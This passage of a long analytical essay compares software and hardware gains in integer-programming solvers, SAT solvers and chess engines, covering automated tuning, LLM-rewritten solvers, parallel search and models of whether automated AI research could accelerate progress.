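where θ is a full list of parameter values, called a configuration, Θ is the set of allowed configurations, and t(θ, i) is the running time on an instance i drawn from the family. Nobody can calculate this expectation exactly, so a tuning program minimises the average over a set of training instances. Its user should then check the result on other instances.

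Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Automated Configuration of Mixed Integer Programming Solvers*, used a local search method called ParamILS:

1. Try the default configuration and ten random ones, and start from the best.
2. Change one parameter at a time, keeping any change that helps, until no single change does.
3. Change several parameters at random to escape this local optimum, then repeat step 2.
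4. Keep the new optimum if it is better than the old one, and return to step 3.

ParamILS saves time by testing each new configuration with a single run and adding more only if the first result looks good. It also stops a run once the configuration can no longer beat the best one so far. If the best configuration solved ten instances in 100 seconds, ParamILS can stop testing a new one that has already used 100 seconds on three of them.

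Racing methods such as irace save time in a similar way. They run many configurations on the same instances, drop those that are clearly worse, and sample new ones near the survivors.

SMAC, a later method from the same research group, fits a statistical model that predicts running time from the parameter values and from features of the instance, such as its size. It then looks for configurations with a large expected improvement, runs them against the current best, adds the results to its data and refits the model.

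A configuration can have a high expected improvement because its predicted runtime is short or because the prediction is uncertain. Suppose the best configuration so far takes 100 seconds, and the model predicts 95 seconds for A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 105 for B, with a standard deviation of 30. If the errors follow a normal distribution and a slower result counts as zero improvement, A's expected improvement is 5.0 seconds and B's is 9.6. SMAC would try B first, although B would probably be slower than the current best.

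Stockfish's developers, who have to work from noisy game results, tune many parameters at once with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). For each parameter, SPSA picks a direction Δᵢ of +1 or −1 at random. One version of the engine moves every parameter by c in its chosen direction, and another moves every parameter by c the opposite way. The two versions play each other, and SPSA updates each parameter by the rule

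θᵢ(new) = θᵢ + a × (S₊ − S₋) / (2cΔᵢ),

where S₊ and S₋ are the points the two versions scored and a controls the step size. Both a and c usually shrink as the tuning goes on.

For example, suppose two parameters are 100 and 40, with c = 4, a = 2 and directions +1 and −1. A version with 104 and 36 plays a version with 96 and 44. If the first wins both games, the new values are 100.5 and 39.5. A parameter that makes no difference moves up about as often as down, while useful changes slowly accumulate.

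At each step, SPSA needs only one match between two versions of the engine, however many parameters it tunes, but it needs many steps. If the two versions differ by 5 Elo and 60 percent of games are draws, it takes roughly 1,900 games for the stronger version's expected lead to equal the standard deviation of that lead. The tuned values then have to pass Fishtest's usual sequential test.

### Large gains on narrow families

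Hutter and colleagues tuned CPLEX 12.1, Gurobi 2.0.1 and the open-source solver lp_solve on seven families of problems, using half of each family for training and half for testing. For CPLEX they tuned 76 parameters, which allowed about 10⁴⁷ configurations. For each solver and family, they ran ParamILS ten times, with two processor-days per run, and kept the configuration that did best in training. The table shows the speedup over the default settings on the test instances that both the default and tuned settings solved within 24 hours.

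| Family | CPLEX | Gurobi | lp_solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines | 2.0 | – | – |
| Knapsack problems | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Auctions, small | 2.1 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Auctions, large | 5.2 | 1.4 | 153 |
| Production lot sizes | 3.9 | 1.3 | 27 |
| Shift scheduling | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Wildlife corridors for grizzly bears | 52 | 2.3 | 35 |

The geometric mean for CPLEX is 4.4, but it falls to 2.9 without the wildlife corridors. On that family, 20 processor-days of tuning gained as much as the 20 years of algorithmic progress that Koch and colleagues measured on integer programs in general. CPLEX's default settings, however, have to work on all kinds of models, and settings that suit wildlife corridors may be bad for shift scheduling. Xu, Hutter and colleagues write in *Hydra-MIP* that no single configuration is generally strong across a mixed set of instances, so they tune several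 configurations of one solver and choose between them for each instance.

Whether tuning is worthwhile depends on how many similar problems the user has. The new settings saved CPLEX about 835 seconds per wildlife problem, so after about 2,100 problems they had saved more time than the 20 processor-days spent on tuning. They saved 1.7 seconds per job assignment problem, so recovering the same amount of time would take about a million problems.

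Tuning also needs training runs that show which configurations work better. On the two families where lp_solve gained nothing, none of the thousands of training runs solved an instance within the 300-second limit, so ParamILS had no basis for comparing configurations and returned the default. A longer limit might have helped, but would have used more computing time.

Tuning can also overfit when there are too few training instances. On shift scheduling, with 50 training instances, giving ParamILS more time led to settings that did better in training but worse on the test set. In a separate comparison with a smaller tuning budget, its settings for CPLEX were slower than the default on the test instances. Hutter and colleagues say that about 1,000 training instances are typically enough to avoid overfitting.

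Like the 340-fold gain from tuning the SAT solver Spear, the 52-fold gain would count as a software improvement in a fixed-hardware comparison. But it came from computation done in advance, and nobody had to understand why the settings worked.

### Choosing a solver for each problem

No single SAT solver is best on every instance, so a program can perform better just by choosing well among existing solvers. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) measures features of a formula, uses them to predict how long each solver will take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. Its prediction models are trained on the running times of all the component solvers on a large set of instances.

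SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in the 2007 SAT Competition, which tested it independently of its developers. Nikolić (2011), in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, proposed a simpler method that finds the training instances most similar to a new instance and chooses a solver that did well on them.

No such method can outperform the virtual best solver. SATzilla can solve only instances that at least one of its component solvers can solve, so further progress still depends on new solvers, whether written by people or machines.

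### Language models as solver programmers

*AutoSAT* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite nine functions in EasySAT, a clause-learning solver of about 500 lines. The functions control restarts, the deletion of learned clauses and the choice of variables. For each of 19 problem families, AutoSAT requested new code from GPT-4o 60 times, ran each new version on 70 percent of the family's instances, and kept it if it was at least as good as the best so far.

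The table gives penalised average times on the training instances. An unsolved instance counts as 10,000 seconds, so an average of 10,000 means the solver solved none of the instances. The greedy search rewrites the functions in a fixed order, while the evolutionary search rewrites one or more at random.

| Family | Default | Tuned with SMAC | Rewritten, greedy search | Rewritten, evolutionary search |
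|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register allocation | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 120 |
| Satcoin | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,758 | 2,037 |
| School timetabling | 1,856 | 989 | 849 | 833 |
| Tseitin formulas | 8,573 | 8,573 | 8,572 | 8,572 |

Rewriting EasySAT's code could achieve things that tuning its existing parameters could not, but luck also mattered. On register allocation, one search found a version that solved everything quickly, while the other used the same number of requests and found nothing.

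Sun and colleagues report that, on the test instances, AutoSAT beat MiniSat and its tuned versions on 12 of the 19 families and Kissat, a much more advanced solver, on four. Many of the test sets are tiny. A family of 20 instances, for example, leaves only six for testing. On one such family, the greedy search improved the training score but solved none of the six test instances.

Testing the results of 60 requests could take up to 49 processor-days per family, because each of the 60 versions could run for up to 5,000 seconds on each of 14 training instances. Sun and colleagues ran the experiments on three servers with 64-core processors.

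They also found that the model could not write a competitive solver from scratch. They used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so this result may no longer hold. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) claims a 40 percent improvement over a more complex baseline solver and 30 percent over leading solvers.

### SATLUTION and the 2025 competition

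*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment. Its system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition. Claude models planned and wrote changes over 70 cycles, working on whole programs instead of selected functions. A new version had to compile and pass correctness tests, including checks of its proofs that formulas had no solution, before it ran on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition.

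Yu and colleagues tested the resulting solver versions on the 2025 competition's problems, which SATLUTION had not used. The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400 problems. The official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 on the same machines, and the runner-up solved 331. If Yu and colleagues picked the three versions because of their 2025 results, luck somewhat inflates the lead.

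SATLUTION's lead of 13 problems is also small enough for the choice of test machines to matter. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner solved 327 problems and the runner-up 321. The winner solved seven more on SATLUTION's test machines, a gain about half the size of SATLUTION's lead. SATLUTION does not appear in the official results, and Yu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves. The comparison is good evidence of an improvement, but an entry in a later competition would be better evidence.

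Language models seem to have helped design the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, although Yu and colleagues describe the solvers they beat as designed by humans. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe its development in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, which is partly reproduced on a programming blog. They used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code. They mainly changed one function, which controls how the solver behaves at restarts.

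If the blog's copy is accurate, code revised by language models had already won the main track, where the organisers require solvers to prove that a formula has no solution and disqualify those that give wrong answers. AE-Kissat-MAB solved 173 formulas with solutions to the runner-up's 163, but four fewer formulas without solutions. However, the language models started from a variant of Kissat that people had already improved, and the official results don't separate the models' contribution from the people's.

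According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that competed in the parallel tracks, the 2026 main-track winner was instead a combination of Kissat and Satsuma, a tool that finds and removes symmetries in a formula. It solved 276 problems, but this count is not comparable with the 2025 count because the problems changed.

### Cheap ideas and the cost of testing them

Most of SATLUTION's cost was for testing the changes that language models proposed. The models cost $1,938, while the tests took about 90,000 processor-hours, which Yu and colleagues value at $9,000 to $13,500, roughly five to seven times as much. The tests' processor time, about ten years, was about 1,500 times the running time of GRASP's published tests, on much faster processors. It was far less than the 2,000 core-years of testing behind Stockfish 15.

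More machines would not have made each cycle much faster. SATLUTION already had 800 nodes, enough to run every problem for two solvers at once. A cycle still took up to 5,000 seconds because it could not end until the slowest runs finished or reached the time limit.

These results favour the compute-dependent view, since changes are easy to propose but have little value until tested, and finding the good ones takes a lot of computing. During SATLUTION's 70 cycles, 11 versions crashed on some problems, four gave invalid answers or proofs, and nine were significantly slower.

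People also contributed more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Yu and colleagues wrote the tests and the initial rules on what the models should avoid. In an earlier trial without those rules, seven of 20 cycles failed and eight produced much worse solvers. The models were good at programming but lacked ideas specific to SAT, so people chose the broad strategy in the later stages. The $1,938 excludes this work and the computing used to train the language models.

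## What parallel hardware adds, and whether software slowed with single-core speed

Even with 800 nodes, SATLUTION could not finish a test cycle faster than the slowest run in that cycle. Chess engines and solvers face a similar limit within a single run, because some parts of a search can't start until others finish. This limit matters more now that most new computing power comes as extra cores. Koch and colleagues cite studies in which the machines used for linear programming became about 1,000 times faster between 1987 and 2001, or 64 percent a year. By their own measurements, a single core then became only about 20 times faster in two decades, or 16 percent a year.

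### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the serial part of a program limits what extra processors can add. If N processors can share a fraction p of the work perfectly, and one processor has to do the rest, the speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

With p = 0.95 and 64 processors, S is 1/(0.05 + 0.0148), or 15.4. Even unlimited processors could not make the program more than 20 times faster. Exceeding that limit requires reducing the time the serial 5 percent takes, with either a faster core or better software.

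### Chess engines on many cores

Alpha-beta search uses the score of one move to reject others, so a program that searches several moves at once loses part of the saving. In Shannon's tree of nine positions, one processor with good move ordering scores only five. Three processors that each take one White move score all nine, because they start before the search has found the move that gets White +1. They take the time of three evaluations instead of five, so they are only 1.7 times as fast as one processor.

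The loss is far worse in a larger tree. In the minimal chess tree eight plies deep, the first move accounts for 1.54 million of the 3 million final positions. Each of the other 34 moves takes only 42,875, because the program already has a score to beat. If 35 processors start on one move each, every processor searches 1.54 million positions, and together they are 1.9 times as fast as one. Waiting for the first move's score before searching the others avoids the wasted work but takes about as long. Engines therefore have to share the work inside the first move's tree as well.

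Stockfish and many other engines use a simple method called Lazy SMP (symmetric multiprocessing). Every thread searches from the current position, some at different depths, and all share one hash table. When a thread reaches a position that another has already searched deeply enough, it uses the stored score. Threads often duplicate each other's work, but they seldom have to wait for one another.

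Doubling the number of threads should add at most about as much Elo as doubling the speed of one core, because a core running twice as fast could alternate between two threads. In Hippke's fast games, doubling the speed added about 63 points for Stockfish 3. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, so it would probably need more than 32 times as many threads.

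Duplicated work also affects Hippke's split between hardware and software, because the eightfold hardware gain counts positions per second on all cores. If the newer chip's sixteen cores duplicate a larger share of their work than the older chip's four, the useful hardware gain was less than eightfold and software's share was above 63 percent.

### The root node in integer programming

A branch-and-bound solver can process different branches on different cores, but it has no branches until it has finished the root node, which means solving the first linear program and adding cuts.

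Koch and colleagues found 13 MIPLIB 2017 instances that took the new solvers over half an hour and that the old ones could not finish. On four of them, a single-threaded run beat every run with eight threads. These four needed little branching, and a hard linear program at the root took most of the time. Solvers use extra cores at the root mostly by running different methods side by side and keeping whichever finishes first. This protects against a bad choice of method, but if the default method is the fastest, the others only compete with it for memory and processor time. A single thread also runs at a higher clock speed.

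Most of the improvements in these solvers aim to shrink the tree, while extra cores mainly help to process a large one. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithms are now to some extent "non-synergistic", which they say was not so in the past. Suppose a solver spends 20 minutes at the root and 40 minutes in the tree, and new cuts change this to 25 and 5. If eight cores can share the tree perfectly but not the root, the times are:

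| | One core | Eight cores |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 60 minutes | 25 minutes |
| New software | 30 minutes | 25.6 minutes |

The new cuts halve the solving time on one core but don't reduce it on eight, so combining them with more cores gives a smaller speedup than their separate gains would suggest. In the time leap challenge, by contrast, new hardware and new software together solved many more problems than expected from their separate gains.

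Supercomputers have still solved some integer programs that nothing else had. *Solving Previously Unsolved MIP Instances with ParaSCIP on Supercomputers* (Shinano, Achterberg and colleagues, 2020) reports solutions to 21 open MIPLIB instances. ParaSCIP runs many copies of the academic solver SCIP on different parts of one search tree and moves work to copies that run out. The largest run used 80,000 cores of the Titan supercomputer, or about nine core-years per hour.

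Koch and colleagues think few instances can be solved by such force. In their main comparison, more hardware would have helped much less than better software did. Giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of 2 allowed them to solve only 14 more integer programs, while the new solvers finished 149 that the old ones could not solve in a day.

### Sharing clauses between SAT solvers

The usual way to run a SAT solver on many cores is to start a different version of it on each one, all working on the whole formula. If the solvers don't communicate, only the one that finishes first contributes anything. They can avoid some of the repeated work by sharing the clauses they learn.

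HordeSat, a parallel solver from 2015, periodically joined the clauses from all its processes into one message and sent it to every process. With thousands of cores, the message became very long and contained many duplicates. *Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud* (Schreiber and Sanders, 2022) describes a successor, Mallob, that arranges the processes in a tree. Each process merges its own clauses with those from the two below it, drops duplicates, keeps the shortest clauses up to a size limit and passes them up. The root then sends the result to all processes. With the same set of underlying solvers, Mallob on 640 cores outperformed an improved HordeSat on 2,560, so better software more than made up for having a quarter as many cores.

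In *MallobSat*, Schreiber and Sanders (2024) gave a later version five minutes for each of 400 competition problems. They compared it with Kissat, the 2022 competition winner, running on one core with a 32-hour limit. The speedups cover only problems that both solved.

| Cores | Problems solved | Mean speedup (geometric) | Speedup in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 257 | 7.2 | 12 |
| 96 | 305 | 12.6 | 22 |
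| 384 | 321 | 22.6 | 63 |
| 1,536 | 331 | 37.4 | 139 |
| 3,072 | 337 | 43.7 | 159 |

Increasing the number of cores eightfold, from 384 to 3,072, slightly less than doubled the mean speedup. The speedup was larger on hard problems. On the 40 that took Kissat over an hour, 3,072 cores were on average 419 times faster, but this is only 14 percent of a perfect speedup. With a limit of five minutes per problem, the 1,536-core run solved as many problems as Kissat did with a limit of 32 hours, using up to four times as much processor time per problem.

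When Schreiber and Sanders switched off clause sharing on 3,072 cores, MallobSat solved only 261 problems, about as many as it solved with sharing on 24 cores. Nearly all of the loss was on formulas with no solution, where the count fell from 178 to 110. They also found that hundreds of identical solvers still worked well together if they shared clauses, because slight differences in when the clauses arrived were enough to make their searches diverge.

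Parallel solvers may face a limit that more sharing can't remove. A 2013 study by Katsirelos and colleagues found long chains of clauses in proofs from ordinary solvers, with each clause depending on the one before. Extra cores can't shorten such a chain, but Schreiber and Sanders reply that a parallel solver may find a different proof with fewer bottlenecks.

Another obstacle, closer to Amdahl's original point, is work that every core repeats. Modern SAT solvers simplify the formula before and during the search, and in MallobSat every core repeated much of this simplification. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere (2025), in *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design*, switched it off. This made Kissat significantly worse on one core, but on 768 cores MallobSat solved 12 more problems and was 3.7 percent faster on average. Their new design simplifies the formula on a single core while the others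 search.

### Cutting a problem into a million pieces

For some hard mathematical problems, dividing the search works better than running many solvers on the whole formula. One such problem asks whether the numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups, neither containing a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c²). Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that this is possible for n up to 7,824 but not for any larger n.

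In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 into two groups, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't join either group. The hard part is showing that every valid division has this form.

Cube-and-conquer starts with a look-ahead solver, which measures how much each candidate variable shrinks the formula, splits the problem in two on a good one, and repeats this on the parts. The list of values fixed to reach each part is called a cube. Heule and colleagues made a million cubes in about 1,000 seconds, then split each one again into billions of pieces in total, which they gave to an ordinary clause-learning solver. Splitting on the same 20 variables throughout would also give about a million cubes, but some would be far harder than others. Their cubes fixed between 12 and 49 variables, depending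 on how quickly the formula became easy.

The computation took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 cores. The speedup was close to perfect because the cubes don't depend on each other. Checking the proof, which filled almost 200 terabytes, took another 16,000 hours.

Better software also mattered a great deal. Heule and colleagues estimated that the job would take 300,000 hours with the splitting rule's default settings, or over two weeks on the same 800 cores. Tuning those settings by hand cut the time by a factor of 8.6. The method is hard to apply to problems in general. Schreiber and Sanders point out that a bad split can produce two problems as hard as the original, so the rules ideally need tuning for each application.

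### Linear programs on graphics processors

According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers for linear or integer programs used graphics processors (GPUs) in 2020. GPUs suit dense, regular arithmetic, but the matrices in these problems consist almost entirely of zeros. The usual methods also factorise matrices, and many steps in that process depend on earlier ones.

PDLP, a solver from 2021, avoids factorisation. It builds on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which keeps a plan x and a list of prices y, one for each constraint. To minimise the cost c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, the basic method repeats two updates:

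x(new) = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))

y(new) = y + σ(b − A(2x(new) − x))

Here τ and σ are step sizes. Suppose a firm needs one tonne of steel and can buy it from one supplier at 1 per tonne or from another at 2. If both step sizes are 0.5 and everything starts at zero, the price rises for three steps before the firm orders anything. The order from the cheaper supplier reaches 1.00 tonne on the sixth step, overshoots to 1.42 and then settles toward 1. Each step consists mainly of multiplying by A and its transpose Aᵀ, which a GPU can do for many rows at once.

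The method's weakness is that it approaches the answer gradually. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) says researchers had long considered such methods too inaccurate for a general-purpose solver, but it calls PDLP's results on GPUs promising. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents an improved GPU version and lists Gurobi, COPT, Xpress and NVIDIA's cuOpt among the commercial solvers that this work has influenced. *D-PDLP* (2026) extends the method to several GPUs. These accounts come largely from researchers who develop such solvers, so they are good evidence of interest but weaker evidence of how often a GPU beats the older methods on a mixed set of problems.

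If PDLP proves reliable, it could help at the root node, where integer programming now gains least from extra cores. PDLP also fits Hanson's suggestion that people switch to known methods once hardware makes them worthwhile. SAT has gained less from GPUs so far. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere cite work in which a GPU made some simplification tasks more than ten times faster but made variable elimination, an important one, only about 1.5 times faster.

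### Did serial software slow down?

In a 2013 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted that serial algorithms would improve more slowly because gains in serial hardware had slowed, while parallel algorithms would keep their pace. The table compares software gains before and after the mid-2000s, when single-core speed stopped rising quickly, though the periods don't divide exactly at that point.

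| Software gain per year | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 64% (1987–2001) | 12% (2001–2020) |
| Integer programming | 64% (1997–2002) | 17% (2002–2012), 22% (2001–2020) |
| SAT, extra problems solved from the 2022 set | 17 (1997–2008) | 6.5 (2008–2022) |
| Chess | about 25 Elo (four decades, if software supplied half) | 47 Elo (2013–2021, CCRL list) |

Linear programming fits the prediction best, since hardware and algorithms slowed by similar amounts. But the algorithms seem to have slowed before the hardware did. In one of the studies that Koch and colleagues cite, algorithms for linear programs became only 2.3 times faster between 1997 and 2001, or 23 percent a year, when processor speeds were still climbing quickly. The slowdown did not affect every kind of problem, since solving models with over 500,000 constraints became more than 20 times faster in those years.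 Koch and colleagues also report little theoretical progress since then, which could mean that good ideas were running out.

For integer programming, the high early rate includes the 1998 version of CPLEX, which implemented a thirty-year backlog of research and left no comparable backlog for later versions. The later rates also include some gains from parallelism, because Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight threads. Their 50-fold gain and the 4.71-fold gain for 2002 to 2012 come from studies that are too different to combine. Dividing the first by the second gives 34 percent a year since 2012, but this apparent acceleration may not be real. Koch and colleagues, one of whom works for FICO, which sells a solver, write that hardware gains have "gone mostly stale" while solvers are "still going strong".

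The SAT record is the cleanest because all the solvers ran on one type of machine. But its early period includes Chaff and the introduction of preprocessing, and additional problems get harder to solve as the easy ones run out. Solvers gained about 7 problems a year from 2016 to 2022, with no sign of a further slowdown. Biere and colleagues link the last big jump to local search, better choices of initial values and more aggressive variable elimination, all of which run on one core.

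Chess software gains roughly doubled in the later period, contrary to the prediction that they would slow with single-core speed. Fishtest and NNUE both arrived in that period. Progress may have slowed since then. In self-play, Stockfish gained about 79 points a year from 2013 to 2021, but at most about 42 a year since version 15 in 2022. By 2022, however, single-core speed had already been rising slowly for over fifteen years.

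In each of these records, the faster period is the one with the bigger breakthroughs. With only four records, a few breakthroughs happening to come before or after the mid-2000s could produce this pattern by chance. There is even less evidence on parallel algorithms. MallobSat doubled HordeSat's mean speedup in about nine years, or roughly 8 percent a year, but there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

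### Parallel tests of serial programs

Hanson's prediction also assumes that the computing power people need to explore ideas for serial algorithms must come from fast single cores. Usually it can come from many cores instead. Developers can test a SAT solver on 400 problems at once with one core for each, and they can divide Fishtest's games just as easily. The number of available cores kept growing after the mid-2000s, so developers of serial programs could run more tests each year even though each test ran little faster.

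Steady progress in serial software could therefore mean either that progress never depended much on hardware or that it depended on parallel hardware. The chess record supports the second explanation, since Stockfish's gains came with a huge increase in testing. Parallel solvers can take even more computing to develop. The experiments for *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design*, including debugging, used about 710,000 core-hours, or 81 core-years.

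A better test of Hanson's idea would use problems on which a single run takes so long that serial speed limits developers. The linear program with 29 million variables is an extreme case. CPLEX's first successful run on it took 139 days, so a developer who wanted to learn from one run before starting the next could have finished only two runs a year, however many machines were available.

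## What these cases say about machine learning research

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, better AI software would in effect enlarge the research staff, because the same chips could run more of these systems. They could then improve the software further. Researchers disagree about whether this loop could keep accelerating without new chips, which some call a software intelligence explosion. Chess engines and solvers are relevant because they are among the few programs for which people have measured software progress separately from hardware progress.

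In 2013 Hanson cited the similar pace of hardware and algorithmic progress as a reason to doubt that self-improving algorithms would make huge gains. Eth and Davidson consider a software intelligence explosion plausible (*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, 2025), and Davidson and Houlden model how far and how fast one could go (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, 2025). Both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Besiroglu and two other researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, explain how to make such estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

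### The returns parameter

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here A is the program's efficiency, which doubles when the program needs half as much computing for the same result. I is the research input at a given time, such as the number of researchers or tests, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. The exponent λ describes how much extra input speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers hinder each other.

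The returns parameter is r = λ/β. If research input grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Doubling cumulative research then makes the program four times as efficient if r = 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r = 0.5.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that I rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if r is above 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With r = 2, the next three doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months if no other limit applied. With r = 0.5, the next two doublings take 24 and 48 months.

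### Estimates for chess, SAT and other fields

The table gives the estimates by Erdil and colleagues. The last column shows a simpler calculation, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

| Field | Research input | r | 90% range | Simple estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Fishtest tests per day | 0.825 | about 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 |
| SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
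| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |

Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 observations of its strength between 2013 and 2024. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure, the total gain over a period of years. They combined it with deliberately vague starting assumptions that allowed r to be anywhere from 0.03 to 37.5. They call the results tentative because one figure is not enough to test whether the model is right.

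The Stockfish estimate measures the return to testing, since its research input is the number of Fishtest tests, which run on volunteers' computers. Replacing Stockfish's developers with AI systems would not add to those computers. Erdil and colleagues put λ at 0.39, which implies that doubling the number of tests per day makes progress only about 31 percent faster. The effect is statistically significant, but they consider the evidence weaker than they would like. People may also contribute more when the engine is improving quickly, in which case faster progress would be causing some of the testing.

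The estimate also depends on how many Elo points equal a doubling of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues used a conversion that works out to 99 points, on the advice of a major contributor to Stockfish. In the later matches between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17, doubling the time added about 62 points in short games and 38 in long ones. With these figures, the same Elo gain represents more doublings, which would raise r proportionally, to about 1.3 and 2.2. The best-measured case therefore doesn't show whether r is above or below 1.

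The SAT figure is probably too high. Erdil and colleagues relied on the statement in the abstract of the time leap challenge that software had contributed at least as much as hardware. They assumed that hardware doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and gave software the same rate, which is a factor of about 1,000 in two decades. Koch and colleagues measured a hardware gain of only 20-fold. With that gain, SAT software would have doubled only every 3.0 to 3.7 years, and the simple estimate would fall from 4.17 to between 2.3 and 2.8.

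Counting authors also leaves out the computing they used for tests. The simple estimate implies that the number of SAT authors grew by only about 9 percent a year. If their computing grew faster than that, including it would lower r further.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do include computing in their estimate for language models. They assume that training efficiency and total research input have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. But published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for the whole training process. With the same growth in research input, r could be between 0.4 and 2.1.

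### When researchers also need computing

The rule that r must exceed 1 assumes that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens when they can't. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

| How labour and computing combine | Condition for accelerating growth |
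|---|---|
| Easy to substitute (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Intermediate case (σ = 1) | r above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of computing |
| Hard to substitute (σ below 1) | improvements get easier to find as efficiency rises |

In the intermediate case, if computing and labour have equal weight, an explosion requires r to be above 2. Only the SAT estimate in the table is that high. If labour can't easily substitute for computing, a shortage of experiments eventually limits research, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion.

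To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which means that computing and labour are easy to substitute for each other. But leading models also grew, and an experiment of a given size may become less informative as they do. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured computing by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

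Neither result is reliable, because there are only 27 observations and the computing data are poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing for research as for training, so the number of full-size experiments never changes in their data. Cunningham and colleagues report a later Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but not shortages of computing for training or experiments.

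Stockfish gives a rough idea of how far good judgement can replace computing. Fishtest used about ten core-years for each change that the developers accepted for version 15, although testing a successful change can take only about one. Developers who proposed only successful changes might therefore have needed a tenth of the computing, but to reduce it further they would have had to skip the tests.

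### How machine learning differs

A solver test takes seconds to hours, whereas training a leading AI model takes months. Solver developers can therefore try thousands of ideas on a modest budget, which suggests that the same amount of insight would produce slower progress in machine learning. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. This helps if small experiments remain informative, but not if experiments have to match the largest models, because a laboratory that can train a better model on the same chips then needs experiments just as large as before.

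Scale is a more serious difference. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, and it treated gains that grow with scale as negligible. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold on small models, and most of the gain they could explain on large models came from changes whose benefit grows with scale.

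The most important change was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time, to transformers, the design behind current language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same accuracy. Modern transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers alone. A better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88 percent of the doublings in the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

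The extrapolation is long, since the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters. The experiments did not cover improvements in training data, and the paper concedes that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But if the extrapolation is roughly right, a laboratory that trained only small models could have mistaken the transformer for a modest improvement. This problem is milder for solvers. Stockfish's newer software also makes up for more computing power in longer games, but even those games take only a few minutes to play.

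Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme example. Let T be training compute, and suppose a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T.

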